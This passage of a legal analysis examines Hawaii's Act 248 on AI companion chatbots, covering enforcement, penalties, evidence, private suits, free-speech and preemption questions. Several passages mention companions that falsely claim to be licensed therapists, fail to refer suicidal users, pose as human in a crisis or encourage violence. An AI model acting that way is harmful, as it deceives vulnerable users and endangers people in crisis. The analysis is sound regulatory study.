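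The operator should save each version of its protocols with the dates it was in use, along with the detector's threshold and test results. If the count doubles in June, a note that the operator lowered the threshold on June 1 may explain why. A companion launched in early 2028 has no 2027 referrals to count, but its operator must still report its protocols.

The log is sensitive because it amounts to a list of people who may have been suicidal. It doesn't have to include the text of their messages. The operator should store the key that links codes to accounts separately, let very few employees see it, and delete it once nobody needs it to check the count.

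## How violations are judged, punished and contested

Under subsection (f), any violation of the Act, such as having no crisis protocol or failing to file an annual report, is an unfair or deceptive act or practice under section 480-2, the state's general ban on such conduct. The subsection creates no private right of action, so enforcement depends on the state.

### What the state has to prove

Section 480-2 bans unfair or deceptive practices without defining them, and the courts have supplied the tests. A recent case concerned Plavix, a blood thinner. The state accused its makers of failing to disclose that it worked less well in some patients, particularly those of East Asian or Pacific Island ancestry. Justice Eddins (2023), in *State of Hawaiʻi vs. Bristol-Myers Squibb Company*, wrote for the Hawaii Supreme Court that a deceptive act has three elements:

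1. a representation, omission or practice;
2. a likelihood that it will mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances;
3. materiality, meaning that the information is important to consumers and so likely to affect what they choose or do.

None of these elements concerns what the company knew or intended, which is why the Office of Consumer Protection objected to the intent requirement in the therapist-claim ban. The state also doesn't have to find a user who believed the claim, because the test concerns a reasonable consumer. A federal appeals court has held that Hawaii law raises no individual questions of reliance, according to the case notes to the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Unfair competition, practices, declared unlawful*.

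The state probably doesn't have to satisfy the three-part test for a violation of Act 248, because subsection (f) makes "any violation" an unfair or deceptive practice. Without such wording, breaking a statute isn't automatically an unfair or deceptive practice. The same notes list a decision that a technical violation of the Truth in Lending Act, a federal law on credit disclosures, did not by itself violate section 480-2.

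The general test still applies to conduct that the Act doesn't cover, such as an advertisement for "your AI therapist" or a false credential from a chatbot that isn't a companion. In such cases, the company can contest materiality. In the Plavix case, the Supreme Court ordered a new trial on deception because the trial judge had excluded evidence that Hawaii doctors kept prescribing the drug after a warning appeared on its label. A chatbot company might likewise offer evidence that users kept using the chatbot as before after learning that their "therapist" had no license.

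The state can also allege unfairness instead of deception. A practice is unfair if it offends public policy, if it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, or if it substantially injures consumers. Eddins wrote that any one of these is enough. The court upheld the finding that Plavix's makers acted unfairly by avoiding research that might hurt sales, even though it threw out the finding of injury. An operator that refuses to test its companion for fear of the results might face a similar claim. The comparison isn't exact, since drug makers have an established duty to warn of risks, but statutes can establish public policy, and Act 248 is now one of them.

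The state also has no deadline for suing, because the court held that the four-year limit on suits under chapter 480, which contains section 480-2, does not apply to the state. In 2036, the state could still sue an operator for having no protocol in August 2026.

### Penalties and the deleted cap

Earlier drafts of the bill had their own enforcement clause. The Hawaii State Legislature's S.D. 2 would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction, attorneys' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, with the $1,000 penalties capped at $1,000,000 per operator. H.D. 2 would have let the director of the Office of Consumer Protection enforce it too. The conference committee then deleted the authority to sue and "recover certain relief", according to its report (Hawaii State Legislature).

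Both officials can still enforce the Act after this deletion because section 480-2 already allows them to sue. Either can collect between $500 and $10,000 for each violation under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Civil penalty*. The deletion removed a clause that expressly gave the state attorneys' fees, but it also removed the cap.

Suppose an operator offers the Dr. Mele character for 30 days, during which 500 users talk to it and it claims 5,000 times to provide professional care. If each claim is a violation, the penalty under the deleted clause would have been $5 million without the cap and $1 million with it. Under the general penalty, it would be between $2.5 million and $50 million.

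| What counts as one violation | Number | Deleted clause | General penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day the character was available | 30 | $30,000 | $15,000 to $300,000 |
| Each user who received a claim | 500 | $500,000 | $250,000 to $5 million |
| Each claim | 5,000 | $1 million (capped) | $2.5 million to $50 million |

How violations are counted therefore matters more than the deleted cap. The operator would argue for counting by day, because the penalty statute makes each day of a violation a separate violation, while the state would want to count each claim, because the ban on claiming to be a therapist covers "any representation or statement".

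The Plavix case favors the state. The first trial judge found that each of 834,012 filled or refilled prescriptions was a violation, because each came with the deficient label, and set the penalty at $1,000 apiece, according to the Hawaii First Circuit Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2024). The Supreme Court vacated the $834 million penalty because of the error over materiality. After a partial retrial, a second judge ordered the companies to pay $916 million (McAvoy, *Hawaii court orders Bristol Myers Squibb and Sanofi to pay the state*, 2024). The companies appealed again, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *State of Hawaiʻi vs. Bristol-Myers Squibb Company* includes a brief on the case.

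Each prescription is a separate transaction, though, while one user may hear the same false claim ten times in an evening. Counting one violation per user seems fairer, but neither the Act nor the penalty statute requires it. Violations are just as hard to count when a crisis protocol is missing. The state could count each day as a violation, which would bring the penalty for a year to between $182,500 and $3.65 million, or it might try to count every suicidal user who got no referral.

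The deleted cap might not have limited penalties. S.D. 2 also made every violation an unfair or deceptive practice and preserved remedies under other laws, so the state could have sought the general penalty as well. The operator would have replied that lawmakers meant the cap to bind the state, but deleting the clause ended that dispute.

Other rules can increase the total penalty. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Penalty*, an operator that disobeys an injunction faces another $500 to $10,000 for each violation, or for each day that it fails to comply. A case note in chapter 480 of the statutes describes a suit in which the Attorney General sought up to $10,000 more for each violation against an elder, which could matter for AI companions sold to older people. If a company's owner personally commits the violation while running the company, the court must fine the owner and the company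 separately.

### Evidence for each duty

Some violations are visible to anyone with an account, while others appear only in the operator's internal records.

| Duty | Evidence for the state | Evidence for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a crisis protocol | No written or working procedure, or one the operator never installed | A dated protocol and logs of its use |
| Make reasonable efforts to refer | Few referrals in tests, an instruction not to mention hotlines, ignored complaints | A high referral rate and prompt repairs |
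| Measure risk by evidence-based methods | No method, or no research behind it | A study of the method on similar users and conversations |
| Not cause or program therapist claims | The claim itself, plus a persona, instruction or training data that led to it | Proof that the model invented the claim and the operator acted when it found out |
| Take reasonable measures against posing as human in a crisis or encouraging violence | Repeated failures and no filter or testing | Filters, test results and corrections |

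An investigator could test a companion from the outside with little effort. If it gave no referral in 20 test conversations about suicide, its true referral rate would very probably be below 14%. Every conversation in the tests by Nepal and colleagues contained a referral, so the operator would have to explain why its product did so much worse.

If a companion claims to be a therapist, the state needs evidence of the claim, such as a screenshot, and evidence that the operator caused or programmed it. The companion's instructions are the best evidence of the operator's role, but the state would need a subpoena to get them and someone who can interpret them.

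The measurement duty will probably be the hardest of the Act's duties to enforce against an operator that has made some attempt to comply. The Act sets no level of accuracy, so a case could become a dispute between experts over whether a classifier tested on Reddit posts is good enough for a companion app. The duty is far easier to enforce against an operator with no method at all.

### Enforcement without new money

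The Act doesn't fund the technologist, attorney and investigator whom the Office of Consumer Protection wanted to hire for this work. In February, the office asked for funding, including for a technologist, but didn't name a total. By March 24, it was requesting $450,000, according to its statement filed with the Hawaii State Department of Education's testimony.

Penalties from one successful case could exceed that amount, since 45 violations at the maximum rate would total $450,000. But the officials collect penalties for the state, and the Act does not reserve any of the money for the office.

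The Plavix case shows how much work a determined defendant can create. The state sued in 2014, tried the case for more than a month in 2020, argued an appeal, retried part of it in 2023 and then faced another appeal. An office without new staff will probably prefer simpler cases, such as an app that advertises one of its characters as a licensed therapist.

The state can use outside lawyers. A note to the civil penalty statute describes a drug-marketing suit that private counsel litigated for Hawaii, which a federal appeals court still treated as the state's own action. Outside lawyers could be useful in a case against a large operator, where the possible penalties justify the effort, but a law firm paid from the proceeds would have less reason to pursue a small app.

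### Whether families can sue

Consumers can normally sue over unfair or deceptive practices under section 480-2. Hawaii's check-cashing law makes violations deceptive practices in much the same wording as Act 248, but it lets consumers seek remedies in court, according to the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Penalties*. Lawmakers had this local model for private suits and chose not to follow it in Act 248.

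Several witnesses wanted the law to allow private suits. In the April 1 file that opens with testimony from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, Jaisimha drew on experience at Amazon and Microsoft to argue that companies weigh potential liability when they decide whether to pay for safety changes. Jaisimha added that the industry had been neutral on private suits in California, Oregon and Washington. Tobin objected that without such suits, enforcement is left entirely to an office with limited resources and other priorities. Caron, who testified as an individual, feared that companies would treat occasional state enforcement as a cost of doing business.

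The main argument against private suits is that a payment for every violation encourages people to sue over trivial mistakes. A class action over one badly worded greeting could cost a small firm far more than the harm the greeting caused. This concern is reasonable, but a limit on damages would have addressed it. The case for private suits is also stronger in Hawaii, which did not fund enforcement, than it would be in a state that did.

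Caron's most serious objection was to language in H.D. 2 that barred private actions "under any other law", which Caron read as immunity from existing consumer protection law. The enacted wording is narrower: the Act may not be interpreted as creating a private right of action or as supporting one under another law, and subsection (h) preserves duties and remedies that exist elsewhere (Hawaii State Legislature).

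Together, these provisions let parents sue for negligence, a defective product or wrongful death, as long as the claim does not depend on the Act. It is less clear whether they may tell a jury that the operator violated the Act. The operator would argue that this uses the Act "to support" a private suit. The parents could reply that they are using the violation only as evidence of carelessness, not claiming a right to sue under the Act, and that subsection (h) does not change ordinary injury law. They would be safest proving carelessness in other ways, for example by showing how reliably other chatbots refer suicidal users to help.

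A family might also sue as consumers under section 480-2 if they can prove deception without relying on the Act. Hawaii's courts don't require a purchase, so the family could sue even if the app was free. But a federal court has held that such claims don't cover personal injury, so they suit a dispute over subscription fees better than one over a death.

### Free speech

In February, the Attorney General warned about free speech, citing the principle that laws regulating speech by its content are presumptively unconstitutional. The warning mainly concerned the clause for minors, which lawmakers then replaced with the narrower crisis rule. In its statement, filed with Tolentino's, the office did not object to the crisis protocol or the ban on AI companions claiming to be therapists.

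An operator that challenges the Act would first have to establish that a companion's output is speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Florida case against Character.AI declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. This helps Hawaii only a little, because a Florida trial court's preliminary ruling doesn't bind Hawaii's courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could consider the point. Hawaii should expect to defend the Act on the assumption that the output is protected.

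Even under that assumption, the ban on therapist claims should hold up in court when the claim is false. Under the US Supreme Court's 1980 Central Hudson decision, the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A state can't punish a statement merely because it is false, and in United States v. Alvarez (2012) the Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals. But that law covered lies told almost anywhere and for any reason, while Hawaii's ban covers only what a business causes its product to claim about itself. An operator could argue that its companion's words are fiction rather than commercial speech, but that argument is much stronger for a psychologist character in a murder mystery than for Dr. Mele.

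The ban is harder for the state to defend when a claim is true. If clinicians did design a companion to treat depression, the state would have to show that banning the description directly serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The operator could point to an obvious alternative, a label that explains what the clinicians do. If a court agreed, the Act's severability clause would let it block the ban for true claims and keep the rest.

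The crisis referral raises a different objection because it requires speech. The Supreme Court has generally allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information about a service. In 2018, it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. A hotline number is much less controversial, and Hawaii lets the operator choose the crisis service and how to word the referral.

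Subsection (c)(5), on encouraging serious injury to another person, may be the most open of the five duties to a First Amendment challenge. This testimony did not discuss it because the conference committee added it after the Attorney General's office had testified. Under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), a state may punish advocacy of violence only when it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Hawaii's clause has no such limit. The state could answer that the clause requires reasonable measures in a product's design rather than punishing a speaker, and that urging one user to hurt someone is closer to soliciting a crime than to political advocacy.

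An operator that wants a federal court to decide these questions will generally need to file its own case before the state sues. In 2020, a federal appeals court refused to let drug companies use a First Amendment claim to halt Hawaii's penalty suit against them, according to the notes in the Hawaii Revised Statutes. After the state files such a suit, the company will generally have to raise its speech defense in state court.

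### Vagueness and the trade groups' objections

A law can also be invalid if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Lawmakers followed much of the Attorney General's advice on this issue and added the office's suggested definition of "sexually objectify". In April, the office pointed out that H.D. 2 did not define terms such as "emotional dependency" and "romantic relationship". The conference committee removed those terms from the rules for operators, although "emotional dependency" still appears in the Act's findings.

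"Evidence-based methods" is now the vaguest phrase in the crisis duties, and "emotion-based questions" is the vaguest in the definition of an AI companion. Courts are unlikely to strike down the whole Act over either phrase, since they usually accept vaguer wording when the penalty is civil rather than criminal. A firm that was fined after choosing a published method in good faith would have a much stronger vagueness argument than an operator that measured nothing and claimed not to know which studies would count.

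Three technology trade groups raised objections to clarity or scope, but each was responding to a different stage of the bill:

- NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Hawaii SB 3001* (2026), dated March 18, matches the content of S.D. 2. Besides the data rules and broad definitions, the group objected to the penalties and warned that public reports on safety systems would help people evade them.
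- TechNet's March 22 letter named H.D. 1 and argued that the bill had moved from safety into product design and data governance.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote on April 1 about H.D. 2. It called the definition vague, asked for the exemptions in H.D. 1 to return, and wanted protections for minors to stop at age 13.

TechNet's complaint seems to have been out of date when lawmakers received it. The Office of Consumer Protection told the same hearing that H.D. 1 used the terms "personal data" and "sensitive data" only in its definitions, so the bill probably no longer contained the restrictions TechNet described.

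The final Act resolves many of the other objections. It has no data rules, and its definition covers companions rather than chatbots in general. Reports go to a state agency and need not be published, which weakens the concern about evasion. But the Act still defines minors as people under 18, and it does not exempt AI tutors that behave like companions. NetChoice had called the $1,000,000 cap on penalties "inflated", but the final Act has no cap, which is worse for large companies.

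### Federal preemption

Federal law can override a state law if Congress provides for it or if a company cannot obey both. The Plavix companies argued that federal drug rules prevented them from adding the warning Hawaii wanted. Eddins rejected this because they had not shown that the federal regulator would have refused the change, and noted that a stricter state duty does not by itself create a conflict. To make the same argument against Act 248, an operator would need to identify a federal rule that stops it from giving a hotline number or removing a false credential.

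Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, offers a more specific defense. It protects online services from liability for content someone else provides. An operator could invoke it when a user creates a therapist character, since the user wrote the description. The defense is much weaker for sentences the operator's own system generates, and weaker still when the operator wrote the persona.

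In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that Act 248 conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override many state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful protections for children. That exception might not protect Act 248's crisis duties or its ban on AI companions posing as mental health professionals, because both apply to users of all ages.
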